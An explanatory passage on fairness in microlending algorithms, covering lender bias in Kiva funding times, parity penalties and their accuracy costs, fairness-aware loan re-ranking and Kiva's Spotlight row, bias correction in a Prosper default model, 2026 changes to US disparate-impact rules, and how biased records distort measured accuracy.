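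Loans also take longer to fund when they are larger or compete with many others. In 2011 Kiva began to relax its limits on how much some partners could post, and they posted far more than Kiva expected. Fewer than 100 loans had expired in any earlier year, but just over 4,000 expired in the first seven months of 2012. The expired loans included types that had always filled quickly, such as farm loans for women in Africa. In workshops that Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held with nine Kiva employees, one suggested funding speed as a sign of possible unfairness, while another doubted that a difference in speed was a measure of fairness at all.

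Slow funding does little immediate harm to a borrower who already has the money, but it can affect who gets a loan later. Kiva described the 30-day limit partly as a way to show partners what lenders want. As an example of loans that tend to expire, it gave loans to male taxi drivers in the Middle East whose faces are blurred in their photos. If a partner responds by accepting fewer taxi drivers, who can borrow ends up depending on lenders' preferences.

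### Preferences for some borrowers

Jenq and colleagues compared borrowers while controlling for loan size, country, partner, sector and posting date. Borrowers one standard deviation more attractive than average raised their money about 11% sooner, as if they had asked for $60 less on a typical $700 loan. Loans took about 12% longer to fund for borrowers who looked one standard deviation heavier, and 8% longer for those with darker skin. Women's loans filled faster than men's. Attractiveness, weight and skin colour did not predict default, so concern about repayment does not seem to justify these preferences. Inexperienced lenders showed these preferences more strongly, which Jenq and colleagues take as a hint of unconscious bias.

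*Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022; revised June 2026) separates features of a photo that a borrower can easily change from those that are hard to change. In 420,908 Kiva loans from 2006 to 2016, men raised about $30 a day less than women, against an overall average of $108. An image-recognition program found a smile in 77% of the women's photos and 33% of the men's, and smiling borrowers raised more. Such differences in style accounted for about $4 a day of the gender gap.

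Borrowers who smile may differ from others in ways the records don't capture. Athey and colleagues therefore ran two randomised experiments, with 410 and 436 people who had given to charity in the past year. They used an image generator to make versions of invented borrowers' photos that differed in a single feature, such as a smile. Each participant chose one loan request from each of several pairs. In the second experiment, one pair showed real Kiva borrowers, and the researchers lent $10 to the one the participant picked.

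Participants would choose a smiling borrower over an otherwise identical one who did not smile about 57% of the time. They would choose a man over an otherwise identical woman about 40% of the time, and a borrower in sunglasses over one without 39% of the time. Age had no clear effect, although older borrowers raised much less on Kiva itself. Either the age gap on Kiva has other causes, or the participants, who were probably not Kiva lenders, had different preferences. Photo style did not help predict repayment.

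Athey and colleagues then simulated how a site could use these findings. Showing lenders more of the photos they like increased lending, but it also raised the Gini index of inequality between borrowers from 0.59 to 0.74. They expect a recommender trained on past funding to have the same effects. Giving men priority narrowed the gender gap but sharply reduced lending. Advising all borrowers to follow the photo guidelines increased lending and reduced inequality, assuming that 75% of those who weren't already following them would comply.

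### Differences between sectors

Sarkar and Alvari asked whether lenders also favour some kinds of business. They used 143,856 loans to borrowers in 57 countries, from January 2010 to December 2014. The average loan took 12.5 days to fill, with a standard deviation of 14.6 days. They compared the loans in each of 12 sectors with all other loans.

A raw comparison can mislead, because one sector may have larger loans or more female borrowers than another. Sarkar and Alvari adjusted for such differences with doubly robust estimation, which has three steps:

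1. Fit two models that predict funding time from a loan's other features, one using loans in the sector and one using the rest. Every loan then has two predictions, $\hat\mu_1$ for how long it would take in the sector and $\hat\mu_0$ for how long it would take outside it.
2. Estimate each loan's probability $\hat e$ of belonging to the sector, given the same features.
3. Average the difference between the two predictions, and correct it using the models' errors on the recorded funding times $Y$:

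$$\hat\tau = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat\mu_{1i}-\hat\mu_{0i}+\frac{W_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_{1i})}{\hat e_i}-\frac{(1-W_i)(Y_i-\hat\mu_{0i})}{1-\hat e_i}\right].$$

Here $W_i$ is 1 for loans in the sector and 0 for the others. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, which its formula for the standard error does not share.)

Suppose four loans have identical features. One is for a shop and took 17 days, and the other three took 9 days each. The models predict 14 days for a shop and 10 for anything else, a difference of 4. The shop loan took 3 days longer than predicted, and dividing by its 1/4 probability of being for a shop gives a correction of 12. Each of the others was 1 day faster than predicted, which adds 1/0.75, or 1.33. The four corrections average 4, so the estimate is 8 days, which is the true difference. The estimate is correct despite the wrong predictions because the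 probabilities were right. The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. It cannot adjust for a feature that is missing from the data.

The table shows how many days longer loans in five of the sectors took than all other loans. A negative number means they were faster.

| Sector | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
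|---|---|---|
| Housing | 6.34 | 7.90 |
| Retail | 0.59 | 4.81 |
| Transport | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| Personal use | 1.61 | −2.26 |
| Arts | −5.46 | −5.61 |

The housing and arts gaps are large with or without the adjustment. Sarkar and Alvari's table shows faster funding for arts, although their text says the raw data suggest slower funding. The retail gap depends heavily on the method. A simpler adjustment based on ordinary regression put it at 3.25 days, and the two adjusted figures differ by far more than their standard errors, which are less than 0.2.

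There are other reasons to doubt the retail figure. Sarkar and Alvari did not adjust for the posting date or for competing loans, although their data cover the surge of 2012. If partners posted an unusual number of retail loans at that time, retail would look less popular than it was. Some of the features describe the lenders who funded the loan, such as their average distance from the borrower. The sector may influence which lenders choose a loan, and adjusting for a consequence of the sector can distort the estimate of its effect. Paruthi, Frias-Martinez and Frias-Martinez (2016), in *The Role of Rating and Loan Characteristics in Online Microfunding Behaviors*, studied 47,790 loans from four months of Kiva data and found that retail loans attracted slightly more contributions per loan than any other sector. The differences between sectors were not statistically significant, and the number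 of contributions doesn't measure funding speed, but retail doesn't look unpopular in these data. Paruthi and colleagues also warn that such patterns may reflect how Kiva displays loans rather than what lenders prefer.

A preference for a sector is also harder to call unfair than a preference for lighter skin. Kiva reported that loans expire when lenders doubt the loan will make much difference to the borrower's life, and some lenders may have that doubt about home repairs. They may be wrong, but a lender could reasonably consider how much a loan will help.

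### Adding an equal-means term

To reduce the effect of sector on predictions, Sarkar and Alvari started from a Bayesian linear regression. This model starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of a coefficient is before seeing the data, and then updates it. Their "spike-and-slab" prior gives each coefficient some chance of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a wide normal distribution, so features that don't help the predictions tend to drop out. They used software to draw thousands of plausible sets of coefficients and estimated the final ones from these.

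They then added a term based on the equal-means constraint of Calders and colleagues and chose its penalty weight, 0.6, by cross-validation. Each model covered one sector and included a label for whether a loan belonged to that sector. They tested models for four sectors on the 30% of loans held back from training.

| Sector | RMSE without the term | RMSE with the term | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10.61 | 13.82 | 30.3% |
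| Personal use | 9.46 | 10.24 | 8.2% |
| Retail | 11.91 | 12.73 | 6.9% |
| Arts | 9.19 | 9.52 | 3.6% |

Sarkar and Alvari conclude that the results remain comparable to those of ordinary linear regression, whose RMSE ranged from 9.31 to 12.06 days. Housing did worse, which they attribute to its large initial gap.

Their description of the results as "comparable" is fair for arts and defensible for personal use and retail. In these three sectors, the equal-means term raised RMSE by about as much as removing all country and lender data from the ordinary regression, which left only the loan's own attributes and raised RMSE by 4–10%. The description does not fit housing well, because the RMSE of 13.82 days is close to 14.6 days, the standard deviation of funding times in the full dataset. A model that predicts the average time for every loan would have an RMSE of 14.6 days and achieve parity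 trivially.

### A term that pushes in one direction

The squared penalty of Berk and colleagues is smallest when the gap is zero. Sarkar and Alvari instead print a term equal to $\lambda$ times the gap itself, which keeps falling as the gap becomes negative.

The invented site with equally many shop and transport loans shows what this does. The model initially predicts that transport loans take 4 days longer. If the site adds $\lambda b$ to the MSE, where $b$ is the predicted time for transport minus that for shops, the best gap is

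$$b = 4 - 2\lambda .$$

At $\lambda = 0.6$ the gap is 2.8 days, and at $\lambda = 2$ it is zero. At $\lambda = 3$ the model predicts that transport loans fill 2 days faster than shop loans. If the site had subtracted the averages in the other order, the same term would have widened the gap, to 5.2 days at $\lambda = 0.6$. Housing loans fill more slowly than the rest and arts loans fill faster, so if Sarkar and Alvari subtracted in the same order for both categories, their term would narrow one gap and widen the other.

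The printed term also seems too weak to explain the higher errors. If $p$ is a sector's share of the loans, adding $\lambda$ times the gap to the MSE raises the MSE on the training data by at most $\lambda^2/(4p(1-p))$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a sector that has a tenth of the loans, this limit is 1 squared day, but the MSE for housing rose by 78. The formulas in the paper add the term to the total squared error rather than the average, which would make its effect far smaller. Either the program differed from the printed formulas, or something else made the predictions worse.

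### How much error parity should add

When the model knows each loan's group, full parity increases MSE by at least $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, as shown earlier. The paper does not give each sector's share of the test loans, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, so this minimum increase is at most $\Delta^2/4$.

For housing, the raw gap of 6.34 days adds at most 10.0 to the original MSE of 112.6. The resulting MSE is at most 122.6, which is an RMSE of at most 11.07. The next table shows the same calculation for the other sectors.

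| Sector | Most that parity should add to MSE | Reported rise in MSE | RMSE at parity, at most | Reported RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10.0 | 78.4 | 11.07 | 13.82 |
| Personal use | 0.6 | 15.4 | 9.49 | 10.24 |
| Retail | 0.1 | 20.2 | 11.91 | 12.73 |
| Arts | 7.5 | 6.2 | 9.59 | 9.52 |

Only the arts result is within the limit. Retail loans took 0.59 days longer than the rest on average, so equalising the predictions should have barely increased the MSE, but it rose by 20.

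The raw gap is the right one here because the constraint compares average predictions without adjusting for other features. Using the adjusted gaps would raise the limit on the RMSE to 11.32 for housing and 12.15 for retail, still well below the reported figures, so the conclusion would not change.

The calculation assumes that the model can use the sector label, that its errors average about zero in each group, and that the test loans have the same raw gap as the full dataset. The first assumption holds, and the second should roughly hold for a linear model that includes the label, but the third is less certain. Without the equal-means term, the four models differ only in their sector label, yet their RMSEs range from 9.19 to 11.91, which suggests that Sarkar and Alvari tested them on different sets of loans. But those sets would need much larger gaps to account for the results. Housing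 loans would have to differ from the others by at least 17.7 days instead of 6.3, and retail loans by 9 days instead of 0.6.

Most of the lost accuracy in housing, personal use and retail therefore probably comes from the method or its implementation, not from parity. Shifting all the predictions for a sector by the same number of days should work better. Housing's initial gap accounts for at most about an eighth of its rise in MSE, which weakens Sarkar and Alvari's explanation for that sector.

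They do not report the gap that remained after they added the term, so we know how much accuracy each model lost but not how much parity it gained. The averages may have become equal, moved closer together or switched order.

### From predicted times to recommended loans

Sarkar and Alvari predict funding times but do not rank loans or recommend them to lenders. They propose that systems which suggest a portfolio of loans while balancing several objectives should include constraints like theirs. Their experiments don't test this, and the models would need changes before a site could use them this way. Each model compares one sector with all the others, so a site with 12 sectors would have 12 predictions for the same loan. Sarkar and Alvari leave a single model for all sectors to future work. A site also couldn't use the features that describe a loan's lenders, because it cannot know them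 when the loan is posted.

Equal predictions could also work against slow sectors, as they did for the struggling students in the tutoring example of Hounzinhin and colleagues. One Kiva employee in the workshops suggested considering how much time a loan has left, so that every loan gets some visibility before its deadline. Predicted funding times could help identify the loans likely to run out of time, but equal average predictions would make housing loans look less at risk than they are, so those loans would get less help.

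## Recommending and selecting loans on Kiva and Prosper

A lending site can help neglected borrowers by changing which loans it shows, without making its predictions less accurate. In *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, Liu and Burke re-rank an ordinary recommender's list for each lender to include more of the world's regions. They chose regions because Kiva aims to give borrowers in all of them equal access to capital.

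### A bonus for regions missing from the list

The new list $S$ starts empty. To fill each place, the program gives every remaining loan $v$ the score

$$P(v \mid u) + \lambda\, \tau_u\, b(v, S),$$

where $P(v \mid u)$ is lender $u$'s predicted interest in the loan and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the correction. If $c$ is the number of regions, $b(v,S)$ is $1/c$ when the list has no loan from $v$'s region yet, and 0 otherwise. The program adds the loan with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats until the list is full.

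The number $\tau_u$ is 1 for everyone in the basic version. In the personalised version it measures how varied the lender's past choices were:

$$\tau_u = -\sum_d I_d \ln I_d ,$$

where $I_d$ is the share of the lender's past loans that went to region $d$. It is zero for someone who has only ever lent to one region, and highest for someone who has lent equally to all of them.

Suppose a site covers three regions and has to list three loans. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the bonus in the basic version is 0.3. The last three columns show each loan's score when the program fills the first, second and third places.

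| Loan | Region | Predicted interest | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Africa | 0.90 | **1.20** | – | – |
| B | Africa | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| C | Africa | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | Asia | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.90** | – |
| E | Oceania | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Sorting by predicted interest would give A, B, C. The re-ranked list is A, D, B, because the African loans lose their bonus once A is in the list.

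In the personalised version, a lender who has lent equally to all three regions has $\tau_u = 1.10$ and a bonus of 0.33. Loan E then scores 0.81 and replaces B in third place. A lender with 90% of past loans in Africa and 10% in Asia has a bonus of only 0.10 and still gets A, B, C. If predicted interest is the true relevance, the list A, D, B lowers DCG by 6% and the list A, D, E lowers it by 15%.

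When each loan belongs to a single region, a shortcut gives the same list by adding the bonus to the best loan from each region and sorting once.

This makes it easier to compare the method with a convex parity constraint. The linear program for equal exposure also in effect adds a bonus, but it gives the bonus to every item in the disadvantaged group and sets its size so that the groups' average exposure is equal. The method gives the bonus to only one loan per region, even in regions that already dominate the list, and counts a region as covered even if its only loan is in last place. The bonus can also overshoot parity. In Liu and Burke's data, Oceania supplied 2% of the loans, but it would hold at least 10% of the places if every list of ten covered all eight regions. With this method, the designer sets a weight, $\lambda$, rather than a limit on the exposure gap.

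### Results on Kiva's records

Liu and Burke tested the method on eight months of Kiva transactions. Kiva loans disappear from the site once they fill, and a $200 loan can have at most eight lenders at $25 each, so there is little overlap between lenders to learn from. They therefore merged loans with the same country, sector, purpose, borrower gender and approximate size into one item. Removing rarely chosen items and inactive lenders left 6,410 items and 9,999 lenders.

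Without re-ranking, a matrix factorization model gave 38% of its recommendations to Asia, which had 25% of the items, and 0.2% to Oceania. The average list covered between two and three of the eight regions (34%). Liu and Burke then raised $\lambda$ until NDCG fell by 5% from 0.103. Coverage roughly doubled, to between five and six regions per list.

They consider a 5% loss reasonable, partly because people rate items inconsistently, so small differences in measured accuracy may mean nothing. The initial NDCG was also low, so the recommender had not matched many of the lenders' actual choices.

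The basic and personalised versions achieved nearly the same coverage, one 69.2% and the other 69.8%. On film data with invented providers, the basic version had covered more providers for the same loss of NDCG. But the personal weight is meant to spare lenders with narrow interests, and an average over all lenders can't show whether it did.

*Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) rewrote the score as a weighted average in which predicted interest has weight $\lambda$ and the bonus has weight $1-\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore means less fairness in this version, the reverse of its effect in the earlier one.

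### A live test with a separate row

*A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach that Kiva tested on its website in 2021. Kiva's loan page has several themed rows, such as loans recommended for the lender or loans that are almost fully funded. Kiva added a row for loans at risk of not being fully funded and left the ranking in the other rows unchanged.

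Most loans filled within four days. The rest attracted little money after that until their 30 days were nearly over, when Kiva promoted them again. To find loans stuck in the middle period, the team trained 30 models, one for each day a loan can spend on the site, to estimate the chance that a loan of that age would fail to fill that day. The system then drew 100 loans at random, favouring those with a high estimated chance of failure, and put the 20 with the highest estimates in a row labelled "Spotlighted by Kiva".

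The test ran for 20 days and compared two versions of the page that differed only in the second row from the top. In the control version, that row showed loans to groups of borrowers. This was normally Kiva's second most successful row, judged by how often visitors added a loan from it to their basket. The test version showed the Spotlight row instead.

Logged-in visitors added loans from the Spotlight row 38% more often than from the row it replaced, and anonymous visitors did so 126% more often. Both differences were statistically significant, and the other nine rows showed no significant change. The paper's abstract reports no significant effect on engagement, which fits the other nine rows but not the Spotlight row. Kiva made the new row permanent.

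Burke and colleagues conclude that fairness need not worsen the user experience, and that the trade-off reported in the literature may be partly an artifact of testing on historical data. The test supports the first claim for the new row. It is weaker evidence for the second, because Kiva did not change its personalised ranking or compare the new row with the personalised one. Forcing slow loans into the personalised row might have had a different effect.

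The label may also explain some of the increase, since "Spotlighted by Kiva" sounds like an endorsement. Showing the same loans under a neutral label would have tested this. The large percentage increase for anonymous visitors is relative to a very low starting rate, and many of them may never have intended to lend. Most importantly, Kiva measured additions to baskets rather than completed loans. The row gave neglected loans more exposure by design, but the published results do not show whether they filled sooner.

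### What Kiva's staff mean by fairness

The re-ranking method applies fairness to regions, while the Spotlight row applies it to individual slow loans. Kiva's staff also disagree about what to equalise. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 employees from nine teams for *The Many Faces of Fairness* and found four ideas of fairness.

| Idea of fairness | Loans it would favour |
|---|---|
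| Best consequences | Those that help borrowers most, or those with the lowest risk of default |
| Equal opportunity | Those to people with the least access to credit |
| Judgement of character | Those to borrowers whom lenders find worthy |
| Duty | Depends on which rules Kiva thinks it owes to lenders and borrowers |

The first idea contains a conflict, because the loans that change a borrower's life most are often risky. One employee called this a false choice, since a lender can relend the same $25 after a safe loan is repaid and help more people in total.

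Equal opportunity conflicts with lenders' own judgements. Employees described lenders who would not fund a beauty salon because it seemed unimportant, and lenders who prefer women even in countries where men are often a household's only earners. Pushing lenders too hard towards neglected loans could drive them away, leaving less money for all borrowers.

Staff who agree on equal opportunity can still disagree about which borrowers lack it, and choosing a penalty or its weight does not settle the disagreement. Women have less access to credit in much of the world, and about 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to them. On Kiva, though, women's loans fill faster than men's. A parity constraint based on Kiva's records would therefore promote men's loans, while one based on access to credit in general would promote women's. Small businesses in the United States pose the same problem, since they are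 in a rich country but struggle to attract Kiva's lenders.

Kiva's employees could only guess at the views of lenders and borrowers. For example, borrowers might care more about the interest rate the local partner charges than about where their loans appear on the page.

### Several goals over time

One response is to pursue several fairness goals and decide for each lender which of them need attention. SCRUF-D, a system presented in *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023), gives each goal its own software module, called a fairness agent. When a lender arrives, each agent calculates how well recent lists have met its goal and how open the lender is likely to be to the loans it promotes. The system uses these results to choose which agents take part, then combines their scores for the loans with those of the ordinary recommender.

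Aird and colleagues illustrate this with four goals. Health loans should appear in proportion to their number on the site, and so should loans to men and women. Every list should include at least one loan to Africa and at least one of more than $5,000. The system picks one goal's module at random, with better odds for goals that recent lists have missed. The module gives a loan a score of 1 if it serves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The loan's final score is three quarters of the recommender's score plus a quarter of the module's.

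The recommender scores six loans at 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, and the list has room for three. For the first lender, the system picks the health module. One of the loans at 0.3 is for health, so its final score is 0.475 and it moves into first place, ahead of the loans originally scored 0.6 and 0.5, which now have 0.45 and 0.375. That list contains no African loan, so the Africa module is the most likely to be picked when a second, similar lender arrives. This time an African loan with a predicted score of 0 gets 0.25 and takes third place. When the third lender arrives, recent lists have met all four goals, so the system leaves the recommender's list unchanged.

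A fixed fairness penalty affects every list, whereas this system makes a correction only when a fairness goal is not being met. The correction can also be saved for a lender who is likely to welcome it. The second lender in the example was unlikely to, having lent only in Central America and the Middle East. Aird and colleagues also allow fairness goals for lenders, such as spreading the loss of accuracy fairly among them.

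### A model against the crowd on Prosper

Lenders on Prosper, a US site where people lend to each other, want a return on their money. The site used to auction each loan. Bidding started at the highest interest rate the borrower would accept, and lenders could offer lower rates. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) used loans from March 2007 to October 2008 to test whether a model could choose loans better than these lenders.

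Fu and colleagues use repayment as their outcome, which depends more on the borrower than Kiva's funding times do. Lenders funded only about 8% of requests, and repayment records exist only for those loans. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 11,717 funded loans and tested it on another 7,812, so the results do not show how it would perform on requests that lenders rejected.

The model was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It did not use the interest rate or the borrower's occupation or location. The crowd's estimates of risk are unknown, so Fu and colleagues inferred them from interest rates, assuming that lenders ask for higher rates when they see more risk. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen defaulted loan was rated riskier than a randomly chosen repaid one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model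 scored 0.741 and the crowd 0.678.

The next table shows annual returns when an investor buys the loans that look safest to the model or to the crowd.

| Amount invested | Safest by the model | Safest by the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| $10 million | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| $20 million | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| All loans, $51 million | −2.3% | −2.3% |

This comparison puts the crowd at a disadvantage, because the loans it considers safest are by definition those with the lowest interest rates, which pay less even if everyone repays. Fu and colleagues therefore made a second comparison at equal risk. They took the loans chosen by the fifth of the crowd with the riskiest investments and removed those the model predicted were most likely to default, until the risk matched that of each other fifth in turn. The remaining loans earned more in every case.

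The model also had an advantage because it learned from loans made later than some of those it judged. When Fu and colleagues trained it only on loans from the previous 180 days, the main results held. For most portfolio sizes, the model chose more borrowers who had low credit scores, had short credit histories or did not own a home. The crowd seems to have relied too heavily on these traditional signs of risk.

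### Gaps between groups in the default model

Prosper's data do not include gender or race, so Fu and colleagues used occupation and area as substitutes. For gender, they compared borrowers in occupations that are more than 75% female with those in occupations less than 25% female. For race, they ranked areas by the Black share of the population and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter. They then retrained the model on each of these smaller datasets.

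The table shows the gaps in percentage points before and after correction. The gender gap is the value for female-dominated occupations minus the value for male-dominated ones, and the race gap is the value for areas with many Black residents minus the value for areas with few. "Approved" means the model's predicted chance of repayment was above a cut-off.

| Measure | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
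|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | −15.0 | −0.2 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| Approved, among those who repaid | −9.9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | −0.8 |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | −16.8 | 5.7 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Average score, among those who repaid | −7.0 | −0.2 | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Average score, among those who defaulted | −5.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 1.1 |

The first row tests demographic parity and the second tests equal opportunity. The last two rows show the gaps that Berk and colleagues' hybrid penalty would square. The original model failed all five tests for both attributes. Fu and colleagues state that the crowd was also biased by every definition, but they give figures only for the model.

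The model favoured areas with many Black residents, but this may be due more to the substitute used for race than to race itself. The data give each borrower's city rather than neighbourhood, so the comparison is between whole cities and could reflect other differences between them.

The gender gap was wider in approval rates than in average scores because many borrowers had scores near the cut-off. Calculated from the published shares, women's average score was about 8 points lower than men's, and their approval rate was 15 points lower.

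### Removing group information from the inputs

Instead of adding a penalty to the training loss, Fu and colleagues changed the data so that each input has the same distribution in both groups. The method depends on the type of input:

1. For a number such as income, they use the borrower's rank within their own group, from 0 to 1. A woman with the median income for women and a man with the median income for men both get 0.5.
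2. For ordered grades, such as credit grades, they first replace the grade with a random number from its range and then rank it in the same way.
3. For unordered categories, they create new categories that are equally common in both groups.
4. For an amount that is often zero, such as overdue debt, they treat "zero or not" as a category and rank the other values.

Among borrowers with funded loans, 40% of the women and 54% of the men owned a home. One way to do the third step is to use three new labels, held by 40%, 14% and 46% of both women and men. All women who own a home get the first label. Of the women who don't, a random 23% get the second label and the rest get the third. Men who own a home get the first or second label at random, and all other men get the third. The label then carries no information about gender but keeps most of the information about home ownership.

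Fu and colleagues then train the model on the new inputs, without the group label. They prove that if the inputs, taken together, are independent of the group, the model's scores are too. But their steps only make each input independent of the group by itself. Suppose high earners have large debts in one group and small debts in the other. After ranking, income and debt are each spread evenly in both groups, but a borrower with a high rank on both probably belongs to the first group. A flexible model such as XGBoost could learn this pattern.

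The correction nevertheless worked well in the test data, and none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The largest was among borrowers who defaulted, where the corrected model's approval rate was 5.7 percentage points higher for women than for men. Only a few hundred women in the sample defaulted, so a significance test could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

Because the method involves chance, Fu and colleagues repeated it 500 times for each attribute. The average AUC fell from 0.717 to 0.702 for gender and from 0.715 to 0.711 for race, which they describe as losses of about 2% and 0.5%. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost 7% and 2% of its advantage over guessing. Both corrected models still scored above the crowd's 0.678, although that figure comes from the full test set.

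Choosing loans with the corrected models was about as profitable as with the uncorrected ones. The gain over the crowd's actual returns was on average 4% larger after the gender correction and 1% larger after the race correction, but both differences were well within the variation between runs.

Fu and colleagues attribute the small loss to weak links between the groups and the inputs, or between the groups and default. For gender, the formula $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ supports a weak link with default. Closing an 8-point gap in average scores should add about 0.0015 to an MSE that is probably near 0.2, an increase of less than 1%. Default is hard to predict for any borrower, so most of the error is unrelated to gender.

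A practical drawback of the correction is that the lender must know each applicant's group to calculate their rank within it. The model then receives different values for two applicants with the same income but different genders. Fu and colleagues criticise other methods for using a separate cut-off for each group, which they say might count as direct discrimination. Their own method seems open to the same objection.

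### What US fair-lending rules now require

Kiva's fairness goals come from its mission, but commercial lenders in the United States have to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, included an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law with a policy that treated everyone alike but disadvantaged a protected group without a good business reason. A lender that predicted defaults without using gender could have failed the test if it approved far fewer women.

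The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule effective 21 July 2026. HousingWire quotes the bureau's position that the act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The change follows an April 2025 executive order that, according to the National Consumer Law Center, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

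Courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to challenge the rule. The NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

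Fu and colleagues left the substitutes for race and gender out of their original model because the law prohibited lenders from explicitly considering either. The CFPB's rule keeps that ban and narrows an exception for special purpose credit programs, which allow lenders to reach groups that have trouble getting credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programs, as the law firm Venable explains in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The law firm Steptoe gives race, sex and religion as examples of these characteristics.

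For a commercial lender, an uncorrected model that ignores group labels therefore carries less legal risk from federal agencies than it did before July 2026. Fu and colleagues had suggested that many sites kept auctions partly for fear of such claims, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a crowd's bias. A correction that needs each applicant's race or gender at decision time remains risky. A fairness penalty on a single model looks easier to defend, because the algorithm uses the label only during training and applicants with the same features get the same prediction. But the label still affects the model's weights, and a court might decide that this also counts as considering race or gender.

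## When the records used to measure accuracy are biased

Almost all the accuracy losses in the earlier sections were measured by comparing a model's predictions with held-out records. If lenders' prejudice slowed the funding of transport loans, it affected those records as well as the training data. A model that removes the effects of prejudice will disagree with the held-out records, and this disagreement counts as error, so part of the measured loss can come from the correction.

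### Recorded error and true error

Suppose the gap between the site's recorded averages, 12 days for transport loans and 8 for shops, comes entirely from an unfounded dislike of transport, and both sectors would otherwise average 10 days. Suppose also that the times without prejudice, or true times, vary as much within each sector as the recorded ones do. Predicting 10 days for both sectors adds 4 to the MSE measured against the records, as before, but removes 4 from the MSE measured against the true times. The price of fairness is therefore 1.04 measured against the records and 0.96 measured against the true times.

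The last three columns of the table show the true MSE under different assumptions about the true averages for transport and shops.

| Predicted gap | Recorded MSE | True averages 10 and 10 | True averages 11 and 9 | True averages 12 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (no correction) | 100 | 104 | 101 | 100 |
| 2 days | 101 | 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 0 days (parity) | 104 | 100 | 101 | 104 |

If the true averages are 11 and 9, halving the recorded gap gives the correct averages, while parity and no correction are equally inaccurate. In general, if the true gap is $T$, a predicted gap of $b$ adds $(b-T)^2/4$ to the true MSE. Parity therefore has a lower true MSE than no correction when bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

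The recorded MSE is the same in all three cases. A site that chooses the penalty weight with the lowest recorded error will apply no correction in any of them, unless it has so little data that overfitting matters.

Predictions can be equal across sectors and still be wrong for both. If prejudice slows transport loans without speeding up the others, the true average might be 8 days in both sectors. Parity still predicts 10 days for both, giving a true MSE of 104, compared with 108 for no correction. The remaining error doesn't affect the order of the loans, but it would matter to a borrower who wants to know when the money will arrive.

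How much bias a model picks up depends on its inputs. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a formula for this bias when a model predicts biased labels as well as its inputs allow. In a simple case, the model picks up the groups' difference in label error in proportion to how clearly the inputs reveal the group. This is why deleting the sector label only halved the predicted gap in the earlier example.

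If the records are biased, the error that parity itself adds may reflect a correction of that bias, but any further error is a real loss. Sarkar and Alvari used funding time to measure lenders' preferences, which may reflect prejudice, so some of the error that their equal-means term added on Kiva's records could be correction. For housing loans, however, the error rose by far more than parity required, so most of the increase would be a real loss even if prejudice caused the whole gap between groups.

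### When a constraint recovers the best model

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when training on biased records under a fairness constraint gives the best model for the true data. They consider yes-or-no decisions with a separate rule for each of two groups. One group's records are accurate, but the disadvantaged group's records label some good cases as bad and omit some cases.

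For example, suppose a site has 800 shop loans and 200 transport loans. In each sector, half of the loans look promising from their features. Of the promising loans, 80% are truly good, compared with 20% of the rest. The records list half of the good transport loans as bad.

| Loans | Number | Truly good | Recorded as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops, promising | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Shops, unpromising | 400 | 80 | 80 |
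| Transport, promising | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Transport, unpromising | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The best rule promotes the promising loans in both sectors. It makes 200 true errors but 230 recorded errors. Ordinary training instead rejects every transport loan, because even the promising ones mostly have bad records. This makes 210 recorded errors but 260 true errors.

Equal opportunity rules this out. If the site promotes none of the transport loans with good records, it can't promote any such shop loans either, and rejecting everything makes 450 recorded errors. The best rule promotes 80% of the loans recorded as good in each sector, so it satisfies the constraint, and no other permitted rule has fewer recorded errors. The constraint adds 20 recorded errors and removes 60 true errors.

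Let $r$ be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, $\eta$ the best rule's error rate, and $\nu$ the share of the group's good cases that the records list as bad. If no cases are missing, Blum and Stangl's conditions reduce to

$$2 r \nu (1-\eta) < 1 - 2\eta .$$

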